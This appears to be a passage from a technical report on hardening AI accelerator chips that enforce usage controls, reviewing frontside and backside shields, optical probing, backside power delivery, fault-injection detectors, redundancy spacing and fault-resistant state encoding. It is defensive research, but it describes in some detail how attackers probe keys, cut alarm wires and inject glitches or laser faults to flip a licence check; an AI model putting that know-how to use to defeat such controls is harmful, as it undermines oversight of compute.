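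Another reason the top layer is a poor place for a shield is that nothing covers it, so an attacker can reach the shield wires directly. A shield on layer 6 has three layers of other wiring above it.

Layer 4 gets the highest rating in theory, but a shield there would force all the sensitive wires into the few layers below it, where they would compete for space with the ordinary connections between cells. This is why Wang and colleagues chose layer 6, and why the layer 4 rating falls from 13.24 to 9.40 in Gao and colleagues' version.

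None of the layer 6 ratings reaches 10, the figure for the best probing instruments. The same shield is rated 9.04 under the rule that the attacker has to leave a margin, but only 4.04 under the rule that the alarm needs a complete cut. Anyone judging a vendor's rating should therefore ask which rule it assumes. Unless the vendor has shown on a working chip that partial damage sets off the alarm, the complete-cut figure is the safer one.

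The 2019 paper also measured exposure on a small system-on-chip with a processor and an encryption unit. The data bus between them was far more exposed than the key wires inside the encryption unit, because the bus was longer and more than half of its length was on the top three layers. A usage control could have the same weakness if it kept its key in a well-covered block but fetched it over an ordinary bus.

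### Making a shield from the chip's own wires

An internal shield runs on middle layers and uses signals that the circuit already produces, so it needs no pattern generator. Wang and colleagues' two papers on internal shields describe much the same design flow, which adds a few steps to ordinary place and route:

1. **Choose the target nets.** The designer names the nets that carry the asset, such as the key. Software then gives every net a score of *I*/(*H* + 1), where *I* is how much the net reveals about the asset and *H* is how hard it is to make the information appear there. A key wire scores 1 and an unrelated wire scores 0. If a gate combines a key bit with an input that the attacker controls, its output may score 1/2. In the 2020 version, every net that scores above 0.125 becomes a target.
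2. **Choose the shield nets.** These must reveal nothing about the asset, change value often, be 0 about as often as 1, and be hard for an attacker to control. They also need time to spare, because a longer route delays the signal.
3. **Add a comparator.** Each shield net splits into two branches. One passes over the targets and the other runs below, and the comparator checks that they agree.
4. **Choose the layers.** In the 32-nanometre library, the shield goes on layer 6. The targets, the comparator's wires and the lower copies of the shield signals go on layer 4 and below.
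5. **Constrain the floorplan.** The software gathers the gates connected to target nets into a rectangle and puts the comparator next to it. The gates that send the shield signals go at one end and those that receive them at the other, so the shield wires have to cross the whole protected area.
6. **Constrain the routing and measure the result.** The software draws the wires on their assigned layers and calculates the exposed area that remains.

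The shield's pattern depends on frequent signal changes in the circuit. An encryption unit may produce plenty of these while it works, but a licence check that runs once a day would be idle most of the time. The designer would then have to use nets from a more active circuit nearby or add a small pattern generator.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on circuits for two standard ciphers, AES and DES. In the earlier paper, the internal shield reduced the exposed area by 90% against a FIB with an aspect ratio of 1. Against the most advanced FIB, the reduction was 78% for AES and 55% for DES. A conventional shield on the top layer reduced the exposed area by less than 18% on either circuit.

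In the 2020 paper, the exposed area fell to zero at low aspect ratios and to at most about 5% at a ratio of 10. Part of this improvement over the earlier paper comes from a broader definition of detection. The earlier paper counts only a complete cut, while the 2020 paper counts any hole that comes too close to a shield wire. The same layout would look safer under the broader definition, so the two sets of results can't show how much the design itself improved.

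The overheads, which don't depend on the detection rule, also fell between the two papers. The table shows them as increases over the unprotected circuit. "Routing" is the extra wiring, and the conventional shield is the one in the 2020 tests.

| Circuit and shield | Timing | Power | Area | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, internal, earlier paper | 5.95% | 5.92% | 2.29% | 16.89% |
| DES, internal, earlier paper | 0.00% | 15.20% | 4.66% | 39.55% |
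| AES, internal, 2020 | 0.32% | 2.79% | 0.74% | 11.60% |
| DES, internal, 2020 | 1.18% | 0.75% | 0.51% | 10.39% |
| AES, conventional | 3.95% | 439.83% | 402.31% | 407.40% |
| DES, conventional | 3.64% | 365.17% | 413.91% | 556.54% |

The figures for the conventional shield are very large mostly because the test circuits are small. For an accelerator, the internal shield's better protection matters more than its smaller area.

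Shrinking the exposed area doesn't reduce the risk in proportion. Wang and colleagues argue, too optimistically, that even if an attacker with the best FIB reads every exposed wire, more than half of the target nets remain covered, so the rest of the key would be exponentially hard to find. The AES circuit has 384 target nets for a 128-bit key, an average of three per bit, and an attacker may need to read only one of them to learn the bit. Even if half of the key bits did stay hidden, a well-funded attacker could find those 64 bits by brute force.

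These results are all calculations from layouts. Gao and colleagues also had a 65-nanometre test chip made with two AES circuits, one protected by an internal shield. They made holes above the same six nets in each circuit and compared microscope images with the layout. In the protected circuit, the holes crossed shield wires, and the team concluded that the comparators should be able to detect them. But nobody triggered the alarm on a running chip, and the team's FIB had an aspect ratio of only about 2.3, far below the 10 that the best instruments reach. The test supports the geometric calculations but provides little evidence about whether the shield would stop the best-equipped attackers. It is also not independent, because the same research group at the University of Florida produced the metric, the design and the test.

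### What the threat model leaves out

Exposed area measures access from straight above the front of the chip. The 2019 paper explicitly leaves out access from the back, optical probing, access at an angle and disabling the shield. Optical probing doesn't need electrical contact, so the attacker may not have to make a hole that cuts shield wires. Access from the back matters most for accelerators because of their flip-chip packaging.

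Shi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Vulnerability of Active Shields to Tilted Microprobing Attacks*, calculated that a tilted hole can damage less of a shield wire than a vertical one. This weakens shields whose wires all run in one direction, even if they occupy several layers. They recommend two layers with wires at right angles to each other, because tilting the hole to avoid the wires on one layer makes it more likely to cut those on the other. Such two-layer shields also did best in the 2019 comparison, which considered only vertical access.

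Gao and Forte used this idea in an internal shield on layers 6 and 7. The extra wires crowded the layout so much that Gao and Forte had to keep a strip on either side of the protected block free of shield and target gates. They report that the shield reduced exposed area by up to 80% and increased timing and area by less than 3%. These results, like those of Shi and colleagues, are calculated, but the overhead is low enough that a specification for a usage control should include perpendicular shields by default.

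Disabling the shield is harder to rule out. Internal shields cover their own comparator, which helps, but Gao and Forte exclude the chip's response to the alarm from their scope. An attacker who can cut the alarm wire past the comparator can ignore the mesh. The list of assets should therefore include the alarm's whole route, up to the circuit that erases the keys or locks the chip.

An attacker can also still reroute the shield wires. Wang and colleagues found in 2019 that the long data bus was the easiest target for a bypass attack but took the most effort to expose by rerouting, because so many wires crossed it. The compact key wires took the least effort. Internal shielding packs its targets into a compact block, which may make rerouting more attractive. The wiring above layer 6 hinders rerouting, but neither paper on internal shields measures by how much. Wang and colleagues suggest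 that an evaluator find the quickest method for each step an attack can't skip, then add up the times. By that measure, blocking one route adds only the extra time that the next quickest route takes.

A shield over the bus doesn't protect a secret that an attacker can read directly from memory. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) reports recovering data this way from a type of permanent on-chip memory that had a reputation for being hard to read.

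It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the most advanced chips. In a 90-nanometre library, layers 9 and 6 are rated 2.07 and 5.63, compared with 3.26 and 9.04 at 32 nanometres, so the ratings improved as the wires moved closer together. But smaller technologies may also have thinner insulation between layers, which reduces the depth *D* and lowers the rating. Wang and colleagues say that nobody can tell how vulnerable a technology is without its specific design rules. Thales lists its shield as proven in silicon from 110 down to 55 nanometres, and Gao and colleagues' chip is in the same range, whereas AI accelerators use far finer processes. Newer work on layout security, such as *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (2025), still cites the internal-shield design, but a buyer should ask for the ratings to be recalculated with the accelerator's own design rules.

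### When the attacker wants to alter a check

Many assets in a usage control need integrity rather than secrecy, and covering wires can help protect these too. The vendor Secure-IC markets its shield as a defence against cutting or forcing wires, disconnecting alarms and altering read-only memory, as well as against reading data. *SALSy* (2023), a method for producing secure layouts, treats frontside probing and fault injection as a single threat because the defences overlap. But a shield designed to hide a key can still protect a usage control's checks poorly.

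The main problem is the choice of target nets. Wang and colleagues' score measures how much a net reveals about a secret. The wire that carries the result of a licence check, "valid" or "not valid", reveals nothing about any key. It would score 0 and the software would leave it uncovered, so the designer has to name such nets by hand. The software traces a secret forwards, from the key to the gates that use it. To protect a decision, the designer also has to trace backwards from the final wire to everything that could change the decision, including the stored public key, the record of used licences and the clock.

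Also protecting nets that are common targets of fault injection seems to require little extra chip area. Wang and colleagues did this in one version of the 2020 design, which raised the number of target nets from 384 to 535 for AES and from 200 to 481 for DES. The area overhead was 3.17% for AES and 0.80% for DES, and the level of protection stayed about the same.

An average reduction in exposed area also protects a key better than it protects a check. An attacker who wants a 128-bit key has to recover most of its bits, but changing a single wire may be enough to defeat a check. A design that covers 95% of its sensitive area could still leave that wire exposed. The specification should therefore list the nets that could each defeat a check if changed, and require that each has no exposed area at a stated aspect ratio and under a stated detection rule.

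The aspect ratio should probably be higher too. The limit of 10 applies to an attacker who needs an electrical contact to bring a signal to the surface. Someone who only wants to break a connection doesn't need that contact, so the relevant limit is closer to 30, and no shield in the table comes near it. Covering wires therefore can't be the only defence against this attacker, and the designer also has to make sure that a broken wire leaves the chip locked. For example, the accelerator could run only while it receives a constantly changing "permitted" signal, or a metered chip could halt whenever the count stops rising.

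The response to an alarm also has to be different. Erasing a secret key makes sense when someone is trying to read it. But a licence check may contain only a public key, and erasing that achieves nothing unless the chip stops working without it.

Altering a check is harder than reading a key in one respect. An attacker who reads a key has to avoid setting off the alarm only until the reading is finished, and can then throw the chip away. An altered accelerator has to keep running without setting off the alarm for as long as the owner uses it, while the shield continues to check its wires.

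## Protecting the back of the chip

Covering wires stop an attacker who comes in from the front, but an accelerator sits with its front against the package and its back towards the cooler. *Security Closure of Physical Layouts* (2021), by the organisers of a layout-security contest at the International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD), concedes that attacks from the back are "more capable, relevant, and practical". The organisers still limited the 2022 contest to the front because entrants could only move cells and wires, and defending the back takes special circuits or extra manufacturing steps.

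An attacker coming from the back of the chip reaches the transistors before any of the wires, so the layout software cannot put anything in front of them. Nagata and Miki (2024) add in *Si Substrate Backside* that designers often isolate a secure zone within the chip and guard its connections to the rest, but that this does not protect against an attack at right angles to the chip.

Layout can give the wires themselves some protection. Gao and colleagues place their target wires between two internal shields, one above and one below. They also count the transistors as obstacles, since an attacker must avoid short-circuiting them, and this reduces the area exposed from the back by as much as 10%. In their calculations, the design left no exposed area on either side against ion beams with low aspect ratios, and added about 3% to timing and area. But they tested only the front of their chip,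 and no arrangement of wires can stop light from reaching the transistors.

### What light can reveal

Silicon lets through most infrared light with a wavelength above about 1 micrometre, because the photons carry too little energy for it to absorb. In optical probing, an attacker shines an infrared laser through the back of a working chip and measures the light the transistors reflect. A signal changes the amount of free charge in a transistor, which slightly changes how much light it reflects.

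Chip companies developed the method to find faults without touching the circuit. It can show the signal at one spot over time, or map which parts of a region are switching at a particular frequency. A variant called laser logic state imaging also reveals values that aren't changing, such as a bit held in a memory cell, according to *Chypnosis* (2025).

Imaging weakens the defence of splitting a secret into several pieces. That defence assumes that an attacker can place only a few probes at once, but one image may show every memory cell in its field of view, which is why *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) questions the assumption.

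Secure memory doesn't solve the problem either, because a key has to leave its memory when the chip uses it. Rahman, Dipu and colleagues (2021) point out in *CONCEALING-Gate* that an attacker can read the key from the registers it passes through. The researchers read a four-bit test key from a 28-nanometre chip through about 700 micrometres of unpolished, unthinned silicon. Such an attack may leave no mark on the silicon for an inspector to find. It needs a laser scanning microscope, but Amini (2021) notes in *A Structure for Protection of Security-Sensitive ICs against Attacks through Silicon Backside* that some older failure-analysis tools are available second-hand or for rent by the hour.

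Optical probing mainly threatens the private keys used for location checks and signed usage reports, but an attacker can also edit circuits through the back of the chip, bypassing every shield on the front. Amini describes earlier research in which a focused ion beam was used this way to change a chip's stored security settings.

### How much smaller transistors help

The finest detail that a microscope can separate is

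*R* = *λ* / 2*NA*

*λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA* is the numerical aperture of the lens, which measures how wide a cone of light it gathers. Rahman and colleagues give these figures:

| Light and lens | Resolution |
|---|---|
| 1,300 nm, ordinary lens | 855 nm |
| 1,064 nm, ordinary lens | 700 nm |
| 1,300 nm, solid immersion lens | 185 nm |
| 650 nm (visible), solid immersion lens | 95.6 nm |

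A solid immersion lens touches the silicon directly, which raises the numerical aperture (*NA*). An attacker who uses visible light must polish the silicon down to between 10 and 30 micrometres thick, which a defender can try to detect.

Even the best of these resolutions is too coarse to separate neighbouring transistors on a current chip. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) concludes that on chips with small features, one spot of light often covers a cluster of gates and is very hard or impossible to interpret. Rahman and colleagues reply that attackers usually want to read a whole gate, register or memory cell, which is much larger than a transistor. In *Nanopyramid* (2020), Shen, Asadizanjani and colleagues consider optical attacks possible even on 10-nanometre technology.

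Both sides may be right about different targets, since a register away from other active cells should be easier to read than a gate in a crowded block. But the 28-nanometre chip that Rahman and colleagues tested is several generations older than current accelerators. A vendor that says its transistors are too small to read should show measurements from its own process.

### Metal behind the transistors

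When Amini wrote, nobody had used any of the published backside defences commercially. The reasons included manufacturing cost, chip area and doubts about reliability.

The best-tested design, from *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020), is a copper wire buried in the back of the chip. The wire winds back and forth across the whole surface, and metal plugs through the silicon connect it to a detector on the front. A current of less than 150 nanoamps constantly flows through the wire. If someone cuts it, the current stops, the voltage at the detector rises and the detector raises an alarm. The detector needs power to work, but if someone cuts the wire while the chip is off, it will detect the cut at the next start-up. A second wire, held at a high voltage, runs alongside the first to help catch an attacker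 who tries to bridge a section, since a bridge that touches both wires also sets off the alarm.

Miki and colleagues built a 130-nanometre prototype measuring 4 by 3 millimetres, with a circuit for digital signatures. Without the copper, a needle on the back picked up small voltages that revealed the steps of the signature calculation. The copper reduced the power of this signal by 26.4 decibels, or more than 400-fold. Cutting the wire with a laser immediately set off the alarm.

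An infrared beam disturbed the circuit when aimed between the copper wires, but not when aimed at the copper itself. The wires were 15 micrometres wide and the gaps 10, so about 40% of the covered area was open to light. The designer therefore has to place the sensitive registers directly behind the copper. The team didn't test optical probing, but copper that stops an incoming beam should prevent that too.

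The detector takes up only 0.0025% of the chip's area. The larger cost is in manufacturing, because the factory has to thin the wafer to 40 micrometres, etch trenches in it and fill them with copper. Miki and colleagues say that this adds little to the cost of a process that already makes plugs through the silicon, but Amini calls the plugs themselves expensive. Some accelerator makers may already pay for them in other parts of the package, so the added cost depends on the product. An attacker could also imitate the wire's steady current more easily than the unpredictable pattern on a good frontside shield.

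In Nagata and Miki's later version, the copper is in a separate slab of silicon, 375 micrometres thick, bonded behind a working chip only 20 micrometres thick. The copper stripes can then be deeper and closer together, so they also block light that arrives at an angle. A sensor measures the capacitance between the stripes, which should change when a tool comes near or someone makes a cut. Nagata and Miki show only simulated results for this sensor.

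*A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips* describes a design from the French research institute CEA-Leti that has a winding metal track and weak points that make the chip break if someone thins it. According to Clarke's *Chip security shield blocks backside hacks*, the track lies between two polymer layers, one of which is opaque to infrared and hides the track's path. An opaque layer also covers the gaps that copper stripes leave open.

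Stacking chips is another way to cover the back. Miki and colleagues mention a proposal to bond two chips back to back so that both outer faces can carry an active shield, though this requires a second chip. In *3-D CMOS Chip Stacking for Security ICs*, Monta, Sonoda and colleagues (2021) instead stack chips that have copper buried in their backs. The copper also helps deliver power to the stack, so it would be useful even without the security benefit.

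### Coatings and scattering layers

Amini's defence is an opaque coating that the chip checks with its own light, so it needs no electrical connection to the back. A small emitter among the transistors sends infrared light towards the back, and detectors at different distances measure the reflection. In a chip of thickness *h*, light that meets the back at an angle *θ* from the perpendicular returns to the front at a distance

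*x* = 2*h* tan *θ*

For a chip 300 micrometres thick, angles of 25, 45 and 65 degrees correspond to detectors 280, 600 and 1,287 micrometres from the emitter. Bare silicon reflects all the light that arrives at more than about 17 degrees. The coating absorbs some of this light, and the amount depends on the angle, so the detectors' currents have a characteristic set of ratios. The chip stores these ratios and compares them with new measurements. If the ratios change, the chip can erase its secrets or disable itself.

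Amini tested the idea on 250-nanometre chips about 300 micrometres thick. A coating of titanium between two layers of titanium dioxide reduced the currents by roughly the predicted amounts, and the effect disappeared when Amini etched the coating off. The coating is cheap, and the factory can apply it at room temperature.

The emitter is less satisfactory because silicon produces light so inefficiently that the emitter has to run at a high current, which can wear it out. The test removed the whole coating, so it doesn't show how small a hole the detectors would register. Each set of detectors can check only the places where its light meets the back of the chip, so a large accelerator would probably need many sets.

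Shen and colleagues propose scattering the light instead of blocking it. The factory would add a thin film of silicon between the transistors and the lowest metal layer, and etch it into randomly placed pyramids between 10 and 400 nanometres in size. Light aimed at one bit of a register would then also pick up changes in neighbouring bits. The pyramids use no power and take up no chip area, but they require changes to some of the most delicate steps in manufacturing.

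So far the evidence for the pyramids comes from simulation. Shen and colleagues modelled 100 eight-bit registers and an attacker who had already observed each one handling 128 unknown keys. The attacker guessed a given bit correctly 67% of the time, against 50% by chance. Shen and colleagues put the probability of guessing all eight bits at about 4% (0.67⁸), assuming that each bit's readability is independent of the others'. In about 20% of the simulated registers, the attacker could still read the bit with high confidence. That is a serious weakness if many chips share the key, because the attacker can try several of them.

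*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* suggests the simpler option of making the chip from heavily doped silicon. The added impurities absorb infrared light without any change to the chip's design. But thinner silicon absorbs less, so the designer would also need a way to stop or detect thinning.

### Hiding signals and detecting the laser

Rahman and colleagues place an extra gate next to each sensitive one and feed it the opposite signal. The same spot of light covers both gates, and one of them is always active, so a 0 should look much like a 1. The extra gates are ordinary cells, so a designer can add them without changing the manufacturing process.

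The team tried it on the same 28-nanometre chip. Without the extra gates, the images showed the key, 0101. With them, inverting the key made no significant difference that a person could see. In four designs with a 128-bit key, the extra gates increased the area by between 0.06% and 2.28% and the power by less than 0.3%.

The disguise works only if the attacker's image is too blurred to separate the features that might give the signal away. In a simulated 32-nanometre gate, these features were 240 and 576 nanometres apart. An ordinary lens can't separate them, but a solid immersion lens can resolve features 185 nanometres apart. Smaller gates would bring the features closer together and improve the disguise. Rahman and colleagues also say that the method works only against an attacker who hasn't fully reverse-engineered the chip, and that they hadn't tested it against laser logic state imaging.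 A government that already has the layout might therefore gain a great deal from optical probing even with these gates in place.

Detecting the laser is difficult because ordinary silicon light sensors don't respond to the usual 1,300-nanometre beam. (Lasers that induce faults often use shorter wavelengths, which silicon does absorb.) Ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose speed depends on temperature, can instead detect the slight warming the laser causes. Rahman and colleagues object that these oscillators take up area and power and often raise false alarms. False alarms would probably be a worse problem on an accelerator, whose temperature changes with its workload.

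### Getting a kilowatt out through the defence

Miki and colleagues' prototype drew 21.6 milliamps, which suggests a power well below a tenth of a watt. A large accelerator gives off around a kilowatt, mostly through the face that these defences would cover. Neither Miki and colleagues nor Nagata and Miki report a thermal test, but a rough calculation shows which materials are likely to cause trouble. The temperature difference across a layer is

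Δ*T* = *qL* / *k*

*q* is the heat flow per unit area, *L* is the thickness of the layer and *k* is its thermal conductivity. Suppose a chip gives off 1,000 watts evenly over 8 square centimetres. With typical conductivities, 375 micrometres of silicon adds about 4 degrees, while 20 micrometres of polymer adds about 125 degrees.

Silicon and copper are therefore plausible materials for a shield over a whole accelerator, but an ordinary polymer is not. Amini's coating is so thin that it should add little thermal resistance, and the pyramids are on the other side of the transistors from the cooler. Thinning the chip may still cause problems, because thin silicon spreads heat sideways less well, which makes hot spots hotter.

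A designer could avoid most of this by covering only the part of the chip that contains the usage control. Miki and colleagues cover the whole back to keep attackers well away from their target, so a smaller shield should at least extend some distance beyond the protected block. The designer could also put the control on a separate low-power chip, where a polymer would do no harm, but would then have to protect the connection between the two chips.

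Heat also provides only weak protection. The attacker has to run the chip with its back uncovered, which makes it harder to cool, but signing a location reply or checking a licence uses only a small part of the chip and so produces little heat.

### Metal that is there for power

The newest manufacturing processes also put metal on the back of the chip, but they do so to deliver power. This design, called backside power delivery, moves the power wires from the crowded front, which leaves more room there for signals. In 2023, ASM International, a society for materials engineers, said that Intel, TSMC and Samsung planned to use it, and warned that it would obstruct most optical methods of finding faults.

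Later accounts agree. According to the failure-analysis magazine EDFA (2025), the metal "blocks direct optical access to the active layer". Thermo Fisher says laser access from the back is effectively impossible unless someone first prepares the chip with an ion beam. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells electron-beam instruments as an alternative to lasers, but the independent sources support it.

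Backside power can also change which face of the chip an attacker reaches first. According to EDFA, the chip's input and output connections are expected to move to the back along with the power. The back would then have to face the package, leaving the signal wires on the side towards the cooler, under a supporting slab of silicon. An attacker who removed the cooler would have to get past those wires, so frontside shields, which give little protection to today's flip-chip accelerators, would become much more useful.

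Manufacturers still need to find faults in these chips, and several teams presented ways to do so in November 2025. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes how to locate faults in a 2-nanometre chip from the heat of its transistors, and a new way to remove the metal on the back. Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Die Level Fault Isolation*, used an electron beam to probe a chip made with TSMC's A16 process, which has backside power. An attacker may lack some of these engineers' advantages, such as the specially designed test patterns and direct connection to test equipment used for the heat measurements. None of the teams tried to extract a secret, so their work shows that the metal can be overcome but gives little indication of what an attack would cost.

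Chip companies also have a reason to make probing easier. At a meeting that month, William Lo of Nvidia argued for including "probing-friendly architectures" earlier in the design process, as reported in EDFA's *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026). Features that help Nvidia's engineers read a signal could also help an attacker, so a designer should keep them out of the block that contains the usage control.

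Cutting power wiring also triggers no alarm. Nagata and Miki point out that a break is easy to detect in a single winding wire, but not in a solid sheet or a mesh, because current can flow around the damage. A specification can count backside power as an obstacle to optical probing, but it should still require a monitored wire over the usage-control circuitry, on whichever side of the chip faces the cooler.

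## Detecting and withstanding induced faults

Shields and coatings keep tools away from a chip's wires and transistors, but an attacker can inject faults without reaching either, by manipulating the supply voltage or the clock. The owner of an accelerator controls the board that provides both.

Usage controls are attractive targets for such faults because they end in a decision. If a fault changes the result of a licence check from "not valid" to "valid", the accelerator runs without the attacker having to learn a key or forge a signature. Secure boot has the same weakness. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* are for an open-source root of trust, the small circuit that checks a device's firmware and holds its keys. They warn that when several checks feed one final "unlock" bit, that bit becomes the target.

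### How a disturbance becomes a wrong answer

At each tick of a digital chip's clock, registers store whatever values the logic gates have delivered. If a drop in voltage slows the gates, or a tick comes early, a register may store an old or meaningless value. Sudden heating and electromagnetic pulses can have the same effect. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) distinguishes these timing faults from bit flips, for which a laser is the most powerful tool. Laser light frees electric charge in the silicon, and the resulting current can flip a stored bit directly.

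According to the survey *SoK* (2025), voltage and clock glitches often affect a whole system, while a laser affects a small area. Placing two copies of a circuit far apart can therefore help against a laser, but not against a glitch that reaches both copies at once.

### Detecting glitches

The simplest detector resets the chip when the supply voltage falls too low. Some microcontrollers have one, but MITRE's *MID-062*, a summary of hardware defences against faults, notes that a carefully tuned attack can get past it.

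A delay-line detector checks whether the logic still finishes its work within each clock cycle. It sends a signal down a chain of gates at one clock tick and checks at the next whether the signal has arrived. The designer makes the chain just slow enough to fail slightly before the real circuit does. One such sensor can respond to changes in voltage, clock, temperature and electromagnetic field.

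Intel uses a delay-line detector in its 12th-generation Core products to guard a small security processor, as Nemiroff and Tokunaga explain in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (2022). The detector monitors the power and clock entering that processor, and an alarm resets only that processor while the rest of the chip keeps running. The same arrangement would suit a usage control, because a false alarm wouldn't have to stop a training run.

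Chips vary in speed, so the factory measures the delay on each one and permanently stores a setting for it. In Intel's first tests, the detector missed some glitches because the setting was too cautious. After Intel changed it, the detector caught glitches of every length tested and raised no false alarms. Intel then hired the security laboratory Riscure, which tried voltage, clock and electromagnetic glitches and failed to get past the detector. These results are some of the best evidence for any detector in a mass-market product. But Nemiroff and Tokunaga don't say how many chips or attempts the tests involved, and they exclude lasers and any attack that modifies the package.

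He and colleagues designed a smaller monitor that a designer can repeat across a chip. It compares the length of each clock pulse with a delay line and raises an alarm if the difference falls outside a set range. A monitor on the "high" half of the clock signal detects nine of twelve basic types of clock glitch. Detecting the other three requires a second monitor on the "low" half, so He and colleagues suggest alternating the two kinds in a checkerboard pattern.

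The monitors miss more attacks when the window is wider. He et al. injected 500-picosecond clock glitches into a 65-nanometre test chip, with 100 trials for each setting. A pair of monitors detected every glitch when the window was 400 picoseconds or less. At 500 picoseconds or more, they couldn't distinguish eight of the twelve types of glitch from normal clock jitter. In other tests, a monitor detected supply glitches as small as 120 millivolts that lasted 9 nanoseconds. It also detected rapid heating and cooling, without raising a false alarm during a slow drift from −40 to 125 °C.

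Each monitor takes up 1,500 square micrometres at 65 nanometres, and an unbuilt version for 28 nanometres would take up 459. Ten of the smaller ones would occupy less than half a percent of a control block one millimetre square. It is unclear whether ten would be enough, because electromagnetic pulses can affect one part of a chip without affecting the rest. He and colleagues lacked the equipment to test such pulses, so there is no measured distance within which a monitor is reliable.

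These sensors are hard to use on an accelerator because its supply voltage dips whenever a large part of the chip starts work. A wider window of accepted readings would avoid false alarms but miss more attacks. Knowing where a disturbance began might help, since a dip centred on the licence check would be more suspicious than one centred on the arithmetic units. The sensor array in *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) could locate a supply fault on a reprogrammable chip.

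A better solution is to give the control block its own on-chip voltage regulator and clock generator. This would also help against software attacks. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues caused faults in a GPU by misusing the feature that adjusts its voltage and frequency, so the owner's software should not be able to adjust the control block's supply or clock.

### Detecting laser light

A bulk-current sensor detects the current that a laser causes in the body of the silicon, where very little current normally flows. Matsuda, Fujii and colleagues (2018), in *A 286 F2/Cell Distributed Bulk-Current Sensor and Secure Flush Code Eraser*, put such sensors in an encryption circuit on a 180-nanometre test chip. The sensors replace the ordinary electrical connections to the silicon body, so they must be spread throughout the protected circuit. The test circuit has 336 of them, spaced 60 micrometres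 apart in one direction and 6 in the other. When a sensor raises an alarm, another circuit cuts the power and drains the remaining charge, which erases the data within nanoseconds.

All this added 28% to the area of the encryption circuit. The team had found that flipping a register took a pulse of about 500 microamps, and designed the sensors to respond to one of 200. In simulations, the sensors kept at least a twofold margin even in the worst conditions.

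Other designs need less area. He and colleagues cite 20% for one that uses light sensors and 3% for one that uses standard inverters on an advanced process. Even 28% would be acceptable for a small control block, though not for a whole accelerator.

According to *DELFINES* (Ebrahimabadi, Mehjabin and colleagues, 2023), analog sensors such as these need careful adjustment and vary from chip to chip, which makes it hard to guarantee a detection rate. In *Power-Off Laser Attack Against Bulk Built-in Current Sensors*, Viera, Backert and Dutertre investigate whether laser light on an unpowered chip could disable the sensors or permanently change their threshold. A specification should therefore require the chip to test its sensors every time it starts.

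Ebrahimabadi and colleagues propose detecting lasers with a delay line. A laser causes one current in the targeted gate and another, usually at least ten times as large, directly from the supply to ground. The larger current causes a dip in the voltage nearby, which spreads through the power wires, so a delay line can detect the laser without being hit. The method worked across a wide range of conditions in simulations of a 45-nanometre circuit. It still needs testing on a large chip, where heavy power wiring might smooth out the dip before it reached a sensor.

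### Keeping redundant copies apart

Because detectors miss some attacks, the circuit should also be able to withstand a fault. The usual method is redundancy. With two copies of a circuit, the chip locks if their outputs differ. With three, it can accept the majority output and continue. The third copy mainly benefits honest owners, whose chips keep working after an accidental fault. An attacker can defeat either scheme by making two copies fail in the same way.

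Layout matters because one laser pulse may hit both copies. *Benchmarking Security Closure of Physical Layouts* (2022), by Knechtel, Gopinath and colleagues, who organised the layout-security contest, compares a laser spot 5 micrometres wide with logic cells from two generations of chips. On a 250-nanometre chip, the cells are 12.5 micrometres high, so the spot covers less than half a cell's height and can pick out individual transistors. On a 28-nanometre chip, the cells are 1.2 micrometres high, so the same spot covers about four rows of them.

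Knechtel and colleagues say that hitting several cells at once may complicate an attack. This is probably true if the attacker has to flip one particular bit, but hitting several cells also makes nearby redundant copies less useful. If two copies of a register are in neighbouring rows, one pulse can change both, and the comparator will detect no mismatch. Ordinary place-and-route software may well put them there, because it keeps connected cells close together to shorten the wires.

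To keep a 5-micrometre spot from touching both copies, the gap between them must be more than 5 micrometres, which is at least five rows in a 28-nanometre process. If the cells were only 0.2 micrometres high, the gap would have to be more than 25 rows. The spacing rule should therefore be in micrometres, because a rule such as "ten rows apart" gives a smaller gap as cells shrink.

A gap of five micrometres is only the minimum. The current from a laser spreads through the silicon, which is why Matsuda and colleagues could place their sensors 60 micrometres apart in one direction, and the voltage drop spreads through the power wires. A cautious specification would require a gap of 100 micrometres or more and separate branches of the power network. These measures are easy to accommodate on a chip more than 20 millimetres wide, and a signal can cross the gap in a small fraction of a clock cycle.

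A buyer should explicitly ask for distance between redundant copies. The contest measured how much of each sensitive cell and wire was exposed from the front, so a layout could do well with its copies side by side.

Placing the two copies of a circuit far apart does not stop every attack. Matsuda and colleagues warn that an attacker can defeat duplication with several accurately aimed laser pulses, and a voltage glitch can disturb both copies wherever they are. The designer can make matching errors less likely by running the second copy a few clock cycles later and storing its result inverted, with every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The same error in both copies would then make them disagree.

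Data-centre chips already correct accidental bit flips, such as those from cosmic rays, and a vendor may present this as fault protection. Matsuda and colleagues consider conventional techniques of this kind insufficient against deliberate faults. A code designed to correct rare, random errors may fail when an attacker flips several bits at once.

### Encoding the decision and repeating it

A licence check is usually part of a state machine, a circuit that moves through a fixed list of states such as "locked", "checking" and "unlocked". *TRANSPOSE* (Choudhury, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a circuit that checks a password. A fault could make it treat a wrong password as a match or skip the comparison.

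The chip stores each state as a pattern of bits. If "locked" is 0 and "unlocked" is 1, a single flipped bit unlocks the chip. An error-detecting encoding uses longer patterns that differ in several places, and the chip treats every unassigned pattern as an error. For example:

- locked: 111000
- checking: 100110
- unlocked: 010101

Any two of these patterns differ in four places, so the circuit will detect one, two or three flipped bits. Each pattern also contains exactly three 1s. Choudhury and colleagues note that a laser aimed at some parts of a register can only turn a 0 into a 1, and at other parts only a 1 into a 0. Flipping bits in only one direction changes the number of 1s, so it cannot turn one valid pattern into another. To get from "locked" to "unlocked", the attacker must flip two bits in each direction.

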